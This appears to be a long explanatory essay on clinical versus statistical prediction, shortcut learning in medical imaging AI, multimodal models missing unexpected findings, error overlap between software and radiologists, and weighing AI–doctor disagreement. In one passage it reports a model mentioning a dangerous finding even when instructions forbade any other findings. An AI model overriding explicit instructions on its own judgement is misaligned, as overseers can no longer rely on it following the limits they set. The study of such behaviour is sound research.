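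Experts who depart from a formula usually do worse than the formula. Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with the informal judgement of psychologists and other professionals, and the formulas did as well or better in every one. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface that Meehl added in 1996, which says that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the professionals.

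People still did part of the work in these studies. They chose the facts that went into the formulas, and sometimes those facts were their own impressions of a patient. The American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that experts are much better at picking and coding the right information than at combining it. On that view, the studies show that people weigh evidence poorly, but give little reason to doubt their sense of what is relevant.

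The broken-leg case suggests a compromise, in which the formula makes the prediction and the expert may override it when she sees a good reason. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl examined how this works in practice. In one study they describe, a formula that diagnosed progressive brain damage from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases. Working from the same test results, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% of cases and experienced clinicians in 58%. When they also saw the formula's answer, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, but both would have done better by copying the formula every time.

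Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions. A good formula is hard to improve by overriding it. A formula that is right in 83 of 100 cases is wrong in 17. If an expert reverses its answer in 20 cases, more than 10 of them must be among those 17 errors for her to beat the formula. If she picked the 20 at random, they would include three or four errors, and the overall score would fall from 83 to about 70. Genuine exceptions are rare, and experts see many things that look like them. The three psychologists thought that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

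These percentages count every mistake as equally bad, which may be unfair to the experts. Suppose that following the formula when it is wrong does 9 times as much harm as overriding it when it is right. By Elkan's rule, an expert should then override it whenever she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 10%. Even if her estimates were perfect, many of her overrides would be needless, and she would score below the formula in a study that counted only correct answers. To make this defence, she would need a record of her overrides and their outcomes, showing that the mistakes she prevented were worse than the ones she made.

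## Do today's systems still fail to judge what matters?

Today's systems are still worse than specialists at judging what matters, by a wide margin for some abilities and a narrow one for others. Many image models still use cues that have nothing to do with the disease. Multimodal models often leave out an unexpected finding when the question was about something else, though radiologists do that too. When a model grades how serious a finding is using a guide that specialists helped write, its grade usually matches a specialist's or differs by one step.

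### Right answers from the wrong cues

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the network is meant to detect. Training does not distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, because using either one lowers the penalty.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, would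 have scored 0.861 on the X-rays from those two systems. The networks could have learned to do this, because one trained to name the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained neural networks to detect the disease, using X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks responded to the letters that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark left and right, and to the position of the patient's shoulders. Their area under the curve was above 0.99 on X-rays from the original sources and below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere.

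For *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to do a deliberately absurd task: predict whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. The area under the curve was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee X-ray carries traces of the patient's sex and race and of the clinic that took it, and diet varies with all three, so a thoughtful person who could read those traces would also beat chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* therefore goes too far in claiming that a model with any real understanding could not have done this. The results do not show that drinking beer leaves a mark on the knee.

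Some shortcuts are harder to spot because the cue does accompany the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that responds to the drain finds patients doctors have already diagnosed and misses those who still need help.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from huge numbers of mostly unlabelled images. Other teams then adapt it to particular diseases, so a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to many products.

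*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, so a slide carries traces of where it came from. All ten models represented the medical centre strongly, and the researchers could predict the centre from the models' output more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on this output named the wrong cancer, it was typically because the slide resembled slides of that other cancer from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models. None was fully robust to a change of centre, but those with more training data tended to do better.

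*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about which hospital an image came from without using it in a diagnosis. The review cites an experiment that filtered the hospital signal out of one pathology model's output. The area under the curve for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, not far above chance. For detecting the disease, it fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so very little of the accuracy had depended on the hospital signal.

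In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Sharma (2026) tested whether six foundation models that read chest X-rays or retinal photographs rely on age and sex. Deleting the information about age and sex from a model's output made disease detection worse in all 12 settings. The model may use age as a shortcut, or ageing and disease may change the eye in similar ways, so that deleting the signs of one deletes some signs of the other. To find out which, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, and of the same sex where there were enough pairs, and repeated the test on the pairs alone. Age no longer predicts disease within the pairs, so deleting the information should reduce accuracy only if the overlap is real. No loss larger than 0.005 remained, so Sharma attributes the original losses to shortcuts.

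On most of the data, deleting age and sex lowered the area under the curve by only 0.008 to 0.026. The exception was a small collection of glaucoma photographs, where it fell by up to 0.09. The healthy people in that collection were younger than the patients, which exaggerated the link between age and glaucoma. Age is a real risk factor that eye doctors also consider, but a model that learned the exaggerated link would flag too many healthy old people. Adapting a model further to this collection nearly doubled how closely its glaucoma scores followed age among people with healthy eyes, but its area under the curve did not change, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

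Multimodal models can also take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six image-based tests without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They then trained a small text-only language model on the text of a chest X-ray quiz. On new questions from the same quiz, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Much of this result is due to the quiz, whose questions gave away their answers through patterns that the radiologists had no chance to study beforehand.

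In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems use the X-ray they are asked about. They asked eight openly downloadable systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. One medical model answered yes every time. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also had the X-rays.

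Four systems did use the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers after the swap. Some of this is ordinary misreading of the new X-ray. But the four read 60% to 69% of the replacement X-rays correctly overall, so they did worse than usual on the questions they had got right before, as one would expect from a reader who leans towards one answer whatever the X-ray shows. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The comparison did not include the leading commercial models, which might do better.

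### Looking for one thing and missing another

Radiologists set a low standard for noticing the unexpected, since 20 of 24 failed to report the gorilla in the lung scans. None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task noticed it, so expertise helped a little. Eye doctors have also missed real disease. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

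Shin gave multimodal models a version of the gorilla test. He added either a yellow star or a faint disc to the lungs in 12 chest images. In each run, he asked one of four models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything, including anything unexpected. When asked to describe everything, the models reported the star 79% to 96% of the time. When asked to count ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it about half the time. Two of the 12 images were not X-rays, but leaving them out did not change the pattern.

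The comparison with people is loose. The open instruction included a hint that something odd might be there, and a radiologist given the same hint would presumably find the gorilla. The rib-counting instruction was to give a number, so a model that replies with a number has followed it. Shin responds that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, and that real hospital software always has a narrow task.

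In a more worrying experiment, Shin gave the models written descriptions of scans, so they did not have to interpret any images. Each of the 64 descriptions mentioned a lung nodule (a small growth) and something that could soon kill the patient, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the heart. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models nearly always included the dangerous one. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, a junior doctor would still have been expected to mention the danger, but GPT-4o did so in 8% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

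Systems also stop searching early for reasons other than a narrow question. *ClinEdge*, published in October 2026, tested seven publicly available systems on 32 real patients' cases, and doctors graded the answers. Only 47 of the 224 answers passed. The two best systems, Microsoft's Copilot and the Indian model Sarvam 105B, passed eight cases each, and all seven systems failed the same 11 cases. The graders noted that systems found one abnormality, reported it confidently and stopped looking. One X-ray showed a broken thigh bone and a broken kneecap, and only two systems found both. On an X-ray of a hip, all seven missed a second fracture.

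Radiologists also make this mistake, which they call satisfaction of search. After finding one abnormality, they become less likely to find another. No doctors took the ClinEdge test, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped looking too soon less often than the systems did. The organisers also chose only cases with a feature they expected to defeat a system that relies on familiar patterns, and they warn that the failure rates don't represent everyday use. Still, on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, so a patient who checked one chatbot's answer against another's would often have got the same wrong answer from both.

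People sometimes notice things nobody asked them to look for. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was sorting pictures for Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classified galaxies by shape. She saw a blue smudge next to one galaxy. It fitted none of the categories, and when she asked on the project's forum what it was, the astronomers did not know. Later observations showed a cloud of gas about as large as a galaxy, glowing because of radiation that the neighbouring galaxy's centre gave off before it faded. Astronomers call it Hanny's Voorwerp, after the Dutch word for "object".

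Van Arkel had the same task as a classifier, and she went beyond it. We can't tell from her discovery how often people do so, because more than 100,000 volunteers took part and the pictures they passed over went unreported. A program such as AnomalyMatch, which ranked the Hubble pictures by oddness, might well have put the smudge near the top of its list, but someone would still have had to wonder what it was.

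Current models tend to turn unfamiliar things into familiar ones, which works against such discoveries. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the malformed characters in handwritten Chinese. The most common failure was to replace a malformed character with the nearest real one, which removes the error the model was supposed to report. Leading models had done the same when they read the nonsense word "cirto" as "grito".

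Leading models often fail to notice even that an image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked them about images without attaching any, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it called the image normal or declined to diagnose. A person whose upload failed could be led to believe they had melanoma.

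### How serious is it?

In 2026, several teams tested whether models grade medical findings and errors by their consequences, the way specialists do. Most used written reports, so the tests measured how well models judge a finding's importance separately from how well they spot it in an image.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, used GPT-5.2 to compare computer-written chest X-ray reports with reference reports. The model sorts each finding into one of four grades, from urgent to expected, following a guide that heart and chest radiologists helped to write. The grade depends on the patient. Hardening of the aorta, for example, is normal at 75 but may need attention at 25. The model's grades for errors matched those of three radiologists in 82%, 81% and 75% of cases, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The comparison covers only errors that both the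 model and the radiologist found, so a serious error that the model overlooked would not count against it.

Most models do worse without such a detailed guide, and they usually err by treating trivial things as serious. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 400 pairs of reports. In half of the pairs, the reports differed in a way that could change the patient's treatment, and in the other half the difference was harmless. GPT-5.1 recognised 98.5% of the serious differences as serious but only 42.5% of the harmless ones as harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.5% and 84.0% respectively.

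These two figures work like sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a hospital used the models to check 1,000 reports that each differ from a radiologist's version, 100 of them seriously. GPT-5.1 would flag 98 or 99 of the serious differences and about 518 harmless ones, so fewer than one in six of its flags would mark a serious difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would miss about eight serious differences but flag only 144 harmless ones.

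*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar tendency in a much smaller test on clinical notes. A clinician graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral, without knowing the grades two models had agreed on. The clinician's grades matched the models' on 14 facts and were one grade apart on the other six. Of the seven facts the models had called critical, the clinician graded four as supporting.

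Overrating danger can be good judgement, since Elkan's formula sets a low threshold when misses do far more harm than false alarms. But nobody chose the models' thresholds by weighing those harms, and the thresholds shift with the wording of the request, which makes the models' grades hard to trust. When Lu and colleagues had the models first list the differences and then grade each one separately, GPT-5.1's score on harmless differences rose from 42.5% to 69.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 84.0% to 51.0%.

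Models also do worse when they must find the serious condition for themselves. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the written records of patients whom an emergency department was about to admit to hospital. A clinician diagnosed 1,000 of these patients from the same records. On conditions that need urgent treatment, no model balanced catching real cases against avoiding false alarms as well as the clinician did. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of the diagnoses that the records stated outright, but only 3% to 31% of those that a reader had to work out from the evidence.

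Outside perception, two tests of judgement about research gave different results. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two research proposals on AI safety was better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is hard to tell from guessing. In Sarah Wang's rerun in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. But in *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. The most likely reason for the difference is that each experiment in TasteVal returned a result that could guide the next choice, whereas in TASTE the model had to predict an expert's opinion from the proposals alone.

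### A gap of principle or of degree?

Some models do notice the unexpected, so the failure is not inherent to machines. Shin repeated the nodule experiment with three more powerful models on 24 of the written cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding, though few of its answers were usable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%. It did so in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade any mention of other findings and said that the model would fail the task for including one. Shin suggests that companies give different weight in training to obeying instructions and to reporting danger. If so, a company can train a model to stop omitting such findings.

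Having a second model check the reports also helps. GPT-4o mini's reports had left out the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. Shin gave them to another model with the original descriptions and asked it to flag anything critical that was missing, without saying which danger to look for. It caught all 24 omissions and raised three false alerts on 24 similar cases with nothing dangerous to find. The cases were short written descriptions, though, and a second model may do much worse with an image that it also misreads.

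Most of the models in Shin's study found the problem when asked about it but overlooked it otherwise. This fits Brian Cantwell Smith's view that machines do not care about the world, but does not establish it, since we do not conclude that the radiologists who missed the gorilla did not care about their patients.

The objection comes closest to being one of principle when it concerns relevance. Zech and colleagues' networks faced the Dreyfus brothers' problem, because recognising pneumonia and recognising the hospital both fitted the examples, and more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not have changed that. Making pneumonia equally common in the training X-rays from both hospitals did help. A network trained on that balanced set did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the two training hospitals. The remedy was simple, but somebody first had to suspect that the hospital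 was the problem.

The gap between models and human experts in judging importance is one of degree, and models can close much of it by following specialists' rules. Those rules still contain a human decision about which harms count. The claim that learned systems lack judgement therefore holds best where nobody has yet said what matters, and the experiments have not shown how much better people are there. Shin ran a pilot on real chest X-rays with nothing added. One model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when counting ribs. However, the models that scored the answers disagreed too often to give a reliable figure. A proper test would need real scans with several findings agreed by radiologists, and other radiologists to read them under the same narrow instructions.

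## What follows when a model and the experts disagree?

When a model flags a scan that an expert has cleared, the patient is usually healthy. In a screening programme with fairly typical figures, about 96 in 100 such flags are false alarms. The other four patients are ill, and the expert alone would have sent them home. Whether the model catches such patients depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the expert's. If both always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and using both would be no better than using one.

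### Measuring the overlap

Accuracy does not show whether a model and an expert make the same errors. If a radiologist and a program each read 100 scans and get 90 right, the program's ten errors may be on the same scans as hers or on ten different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which counts how often two readers are both right or both wrong and then corrects for chance.

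If the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scans and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. The formula is:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 92% of the scans, the value is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. They then share six of their ten errors, and each makes four that the other avoids. If their errors were unrelated, they would share one and each make nine others. A value of 1 means that their errors always coincide, 0 means that they overlap no more than chance would give, and a negative value means that they overlap less than that.

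Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate readers, an error consistency of 0.56, for example, is what would result if the second reader copied the first on 56% of cases and answered independently on the rest. This interpretation doesn't hold when the readers differ in accuracy. A reader who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 75% of the time must differ on at least 20% of cases, so their error consistency cannot exceed 0.27, even if the weaker reader gets wrong every case that the better one does. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that the margin of uncertainty is about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases, so we would learn very little from a test with 50 scans.

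Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of 16 older networks with those of volunteers who saw each altered picture of an everyday object for a fifth of a second. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance. The networks' errors were more alike than the volunteers' were, so a second network of that kind would have been a poor check on the first.

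The gap has since narrowed. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and a large openly available network. Blurring the pictures before the network received them raised its value to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. A person who sees a picture for a fifth of a second gets mostly coarse detail, so the blur gave the network something closer to what people had seen. On the unusual images of *LAION-C* (2025), values for modern networks range from 0.15 to 0.45.

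The blur makes the network less accurate and its errors more like those people already make, so it would suit a psychologist who wants a model of human vision but not a hospital that wants a second reader. Wolff and colleagues suspect that this trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people is fundamental, since a machine more accurate than people must use features that people do not.

### Different blind spots

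In medicine, the overlap between the details that models and experts rely on varies with the type of finding. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms to find out which details radiologists and neural networks used. Ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each at a randomly chosen level of blur, and five networks read every examination at every level. Blurring made the networks worse at distinguishing cancerous soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, but barely changed the radiologists' readings of these lesions.

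Radiologists had also marked the most suspicious regions on 120 of the examinations. Blurring only the area outside those regions harmed the networks' reading of soft-tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole picture, so much of the detail they used was outside the marked regions. Networks trained on blurred mammograms distinguished these cancers about as well as the original networks, without that detail. Makino and colleagues suspect that the original networks relied on a lesion's edges and the radiologists on its bright interior. In dense breasts the surrounding tissue often hides the edges, so a network that needs them could fail on patients whom a radiologist would diagnose correctly. But the test included only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions.

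Software and radiologists also raise false alarms over different things. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* describes a study of 3,183 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a 3D picture. The software and the radiologists each raised false alarms on just under 10% of the examinations. The software alone did so on 233, the radiologists alone on 237, and both on 71. That overlap is small, though larger than the 30 or so examinations expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Even on those 71 examinations, they had only 49 findings in common, so on at least 22 they shared none.

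Benign calcifications (harmless specks of calcium) made up 40% of the findings that only the software flagged, while masses made up 47% of those that only the radiologists flagged. The women with false alarms from the software alone were older than those whom only the radiologists flagged, and more of them had had breast surgery (37% versus 11%). One in eight of the software's findings was a harmless change left by an operation, which a radiologist who knew the patient's history could have dismissed.

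People seem best at catching machine errors they would not make themselves. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two readers corrected 63% of the software's false alarms over large benign calcifications, 46% of those over small ones and 21% of those over benign masses. The last figure comes from just 42 masses, but it fits the tomosynthesis study, in which masses were the radiologists' own most common false alarm.

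AI programs and radiologists miss some of the same cancers, but not all. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a Korean review of 1,097 invasive cancers, 14% of which a commercial program missed. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers to be actionable, meaning that the mammogram showed enough to justify doing something. A cancer is easier to see once one knows it is there, so it may be more informative that radiologists had missed about a third of the same cancers in practice.

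The overlap was larger in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which covers 454 cancers that developed in the other breast of women already treated for breast cancer. Software and radiologists both found 205 of the cancers on the mammograms and both missed 145. The software alone found 66, and the radiologists alone found 38. They agreed on 77% of the cancers, compared with 51% expected by chance, so their error consistency was about 0.54. Together they found 309 cancers (68%), but they would have found about 369 if their misses had been unrelated.

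### When two judgements beat one

Combining two readers' answers helps more when their errors overlap less. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), by Jonathon Phillips, Amy Yates and colleagues, was an early demonstration of this. Professional face examiners rated how likely it was that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best algorithm was about as accurate as a typical examiner. Combining one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

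In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues showed, in theory and with a large set of image classifications, that a person and a machine together can beat pairs of people and pairs of machines, even if one partner is weaker. The gap between the partners must stay within a limit, which is wider when their confidence is less correlated.

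A simplified case shows why. Suppose each reader gives every patient a score, and the scores of ill and of healthy patients follow bell curves with the same spread. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread. For readers with strengths *d*₁ and *d*₂ whose scores have a correlation of *r* among patients of the same status, the best weighted combination has a strength *d* given by:

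*d*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r* *d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)

A radiologist with a strength of 2 has an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. Adding a partner who is nearly as good (strength 1.8, area 0.90) but whose scores correlate with hers at 0.8 leaves the combined area at 0.92. Adding a much weaker partner (strength 1.2, area 0.80) with a correlation of only 0.2 raises it to 0.94. When *d*₂ equals *r* × *d*₁, the combined strength is *d*₁, so the partner adds nothing.

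All this concerns averages over many cases. A doctor faces one patient at a time and has to work out why the answers differ.

### Four reasons for a disagreement

Suppose a program flags a mammogram that a radiologist has cleared. She may have missed a tumour. The program may have responded to something harmless, such as a calcified artery, or to a shortcut it learned in training. The label used to judge them may also be wrong. If a biopsy needle misses a tumour and collects healthy tissue, the records will list a correct flag as a false alarm. Or the two may have answered different questions. The program may have scored the chance that a cancer is present, while the radiologist was deciding whether a frail 92-year-old patient would benefit from finding it.

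A third reader or another kind of scan can help show whether the radiologist missed something. Engineers can test whether the program relied on a shortcut by covering the flagged area and running it again. It may take a repeat biopsy or months of follow-up to reveal a wrong label. If the program and the radiologist were answering different questions, better images will not help, because both answers may be right.

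*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a history of bleeding who has a small blood clot in the lung. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient and give nothing. Their readings of the scan match. Both recommendations are cautious, but the program's guards against the clot and the doctor's against a haemorrhage. The doctor has also seen that the patient is stable and heard how much he fears the drug, information the program lacks.

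Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement should be examined too. A doctor and a program can make the same mistake, and the doctor may then become more confident in it. The value of an agreement, like that of a disagreement, depends on how much their errors overlap.

### How likely is the model to be right?

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1% have a disease. The expert has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, as in earlier examples. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and its errors are unrelated to the expert's.

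| Who flags the case | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Expert only | 15 | 188 | 7% |
| Model only | 20 | 485 | 4% |
| Neither | 5 | 9,217 | 0.05% |

The expert misses 25 of the 100 ill people, and the model flags 20 (80%) of them. She clears 9,702 healthy people, and the model flags about 485 (5%) of them. So about 4% of the people flagged only by the model are ill, and the rest are false alarms. The rate of illness in this group is still four times the rate in the whole population.

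Working with odds gives the same result more quickly. Before anyone reads the scan, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. An expert clears 25% of ill people and 98% of healthy ones, so her "no" multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.98, or about 0.26. The model flags 80% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones, so its flag multiplies them by 16. Together, the two answers raise the odds about fourfold, to roughly 4 to 99.

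By Elkan's rule, 4% justifies a further test if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. Testing further is easy to defend when the disease is a deadly cancer and the test is a cheap, harmless second scan, but usually not when the test is an operation.

If the model and the expert tend to make the same errors, a flag from the model alone is weaker evidence of illness. Suppose the error consistency among ill people is 0.54, as it was for the breast cancer survivors. The model then finds about 11 of the expert's 25 misses instead of 20. If the number of false alarms stays the same, the chance that a person flagged by the model alone is ill falls to about 2%.

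*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports on 54,991 women in Sweden whose mammograms two radiologists and a program read independently. If any of the three flagged a case, a group discussion decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The program alone flagged 1,886 women. The discussions led to recalls for 86 of them, and 19 had cancer. That is 1.0% of the women flagged only by the program, compared with about 0.4% of all women in the trial.

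The discussion groups were more willing to trust a colleague than the program. They recalled 263 of the 1,858 women flagged by only one radiologist, about three times the rate for women flagged only by the program, but found just nine cancers. Of these recalled women, 3.4% had cancer, compared with 22% of the 86 recalled after only the program had flagged them. The cancer rate must be much lower among the program's other 1,800 flags, because the groups recalled the women who looked most worrying to the radiologists. If it were also 22%, the groups would have sent home about 400 women with cancer, more than the trial found in total. The actual rate can't be determined from the recalls.

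Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, can give part of the answer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to count them once enough time had passed.

### The patients nobody tested

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They know the outcome only for people whom somebody chose to test, and that choice was not random. As a result, a model's disagreements with doctors can look like the doctors' mistakes when they are not.

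Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with records that look identical. The doctor can see the patients, but the program has only their records. She tests 200 who are pale and sweating and finds a blocked heart artery in 40 of them, or 20%. She sends the other 800 home, and eight of those have a blockage. A program trained on the tested patients learns that people with such records have a 20% chance of a blockage, and applies this to all 1,000. Its estimate implies that the doctor sent home 160 people with blocked arteries. The actual number is eight, because she could see who was pale and sweating and the records didn't include this.

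In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the doctor Ziad Obermeyer trained a program to predict which emergency patients would turn out to have a heart attack if tested, then looked for cases where doctors' choices did not fit the predicted risk. One kind of disagreement was easy to check. Where doctors had tested patients whom the program rated as low risk, the results were available, and the tests had seldom helped anyone.

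Some patients were rated high risk by the program but not tested by doctors. It was harder to judge whether the doctors were right about these patients, since they had no test results. The two researchers looked instead at what happened to them afterwards, which could be known whether or not a doctor had ordered a test. Many went on to have serious heart problems or die, at rates too high for the doctors to have been right about the group as a whole.

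But some of those patients might have been too frail to benefit from testing. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared hospital shifts that test more people with shifts that test fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, and those who arrive on either kind are much alike. High-risk patients fared better when they arrived on a shift that tested more, but low-risk patients did not. The doctors were testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. One reason seemed to be that they gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

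Screening records have the same gap. A hospital could fill it by giving a more sensitive scan to a random sample of the patients flagged only by the model. If 4% of them are ill, 500 scans would find about 20 cases, and the result would not depend on which patients a radiologist had found suspicious.

### Should an expert treat a program as a peer?

Philosophers have long argued over what a person should do when an epistemic peer, someone equally competent with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. In a well-known example by David Christensen (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. It would be odd for either of them to stay as confident as before. On the conciliatory view, each should move towards the other's answer. Opponents reply that the friend who added correctly still has good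 grounds for her answer, despite the other's mistake. Justin defends the conciliatory view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, though he concedes that a critic has already written the view's "obituary".

Pozzi and colleagues doubt that "peer" is the right term for a program as accurate as a radiologist, because the usual tests of a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to a program. The doctor and the program also have different evidence, since the doctor has met the patient.

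Some writers on medical ethics think the doctor should defer to the model. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that she has an epistemic duty to align her verdict with a system that is more reliable than she is, although they worry about what this does to patients' say in their own care. Pozzi and colleagues object that such arguments rely on inflated claims of accuracy and neglect the experience and patients' accounts that inform a decision. Regulators tend to take the opposite side. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, but this requirement does not specify when a doctor should do so.

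Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that any disagreement between a doctor and a program should go to a second doctor. The two doctors can give each other reasons and share the responsibility, which no program can do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have time to wait, and that the second doctor may recommend a third treatment. They would rather the first doctor treat the disagreement as a warning of uncertainty. In their example, she might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the program had first suggested.

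The figures in the table suggest that none of the simple rules is right for screening. After clearing a scan, the expert should put the chance of disease at about 0.26%. If she had only the model's flag to go on, she should put it at 14%. Averaging the two would give 7%, but the correct figure is 4%. Averaging can also give a figure that is too low. If a doctor and a program with independent evidence each start from even odds and arrive at 70%, the combined chance is 84%. How far the expert should move depends on both readers' error rates, the overlap in their errors and how common the disease is, not on whether she regards the program as a peer.

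A doctor can use a program's error rates to decide how much weight to give its opinion without knowing its reasons, as she would with a pregnancy test. But error rates are averages over past patients, and the patient in front of her may be an exception. If a colleague says that a lump has a ragged edge, a radiologist can look again and may find that it is a fold of skin. A score alone gives her nothing to check. A mark on the image helps because it shows her where to look, but a written explanation may not help, since leading multimodal models have confidently described images that nobody had given them. The difficulty of checking an opaque system's reasons is the best argument for giving it less weight than a human reader with the same record, especially for unusual patients, for whom that record is the least reliable guide.

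Kempt and Nagel's rule looks more practical in screening than in an emergency. A second radiologist as good as the first would have to read the 505 scans out of 10,000 that only the model flagged. If her errors were unrelated to her colleague's, she would find 15 of the 20 ill people among them and raise about ten false alarms. She would probably find fewer, because radiologists have similar training and tend to miss similar things.

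## Which overlooked patterns have such disagreements revealed?

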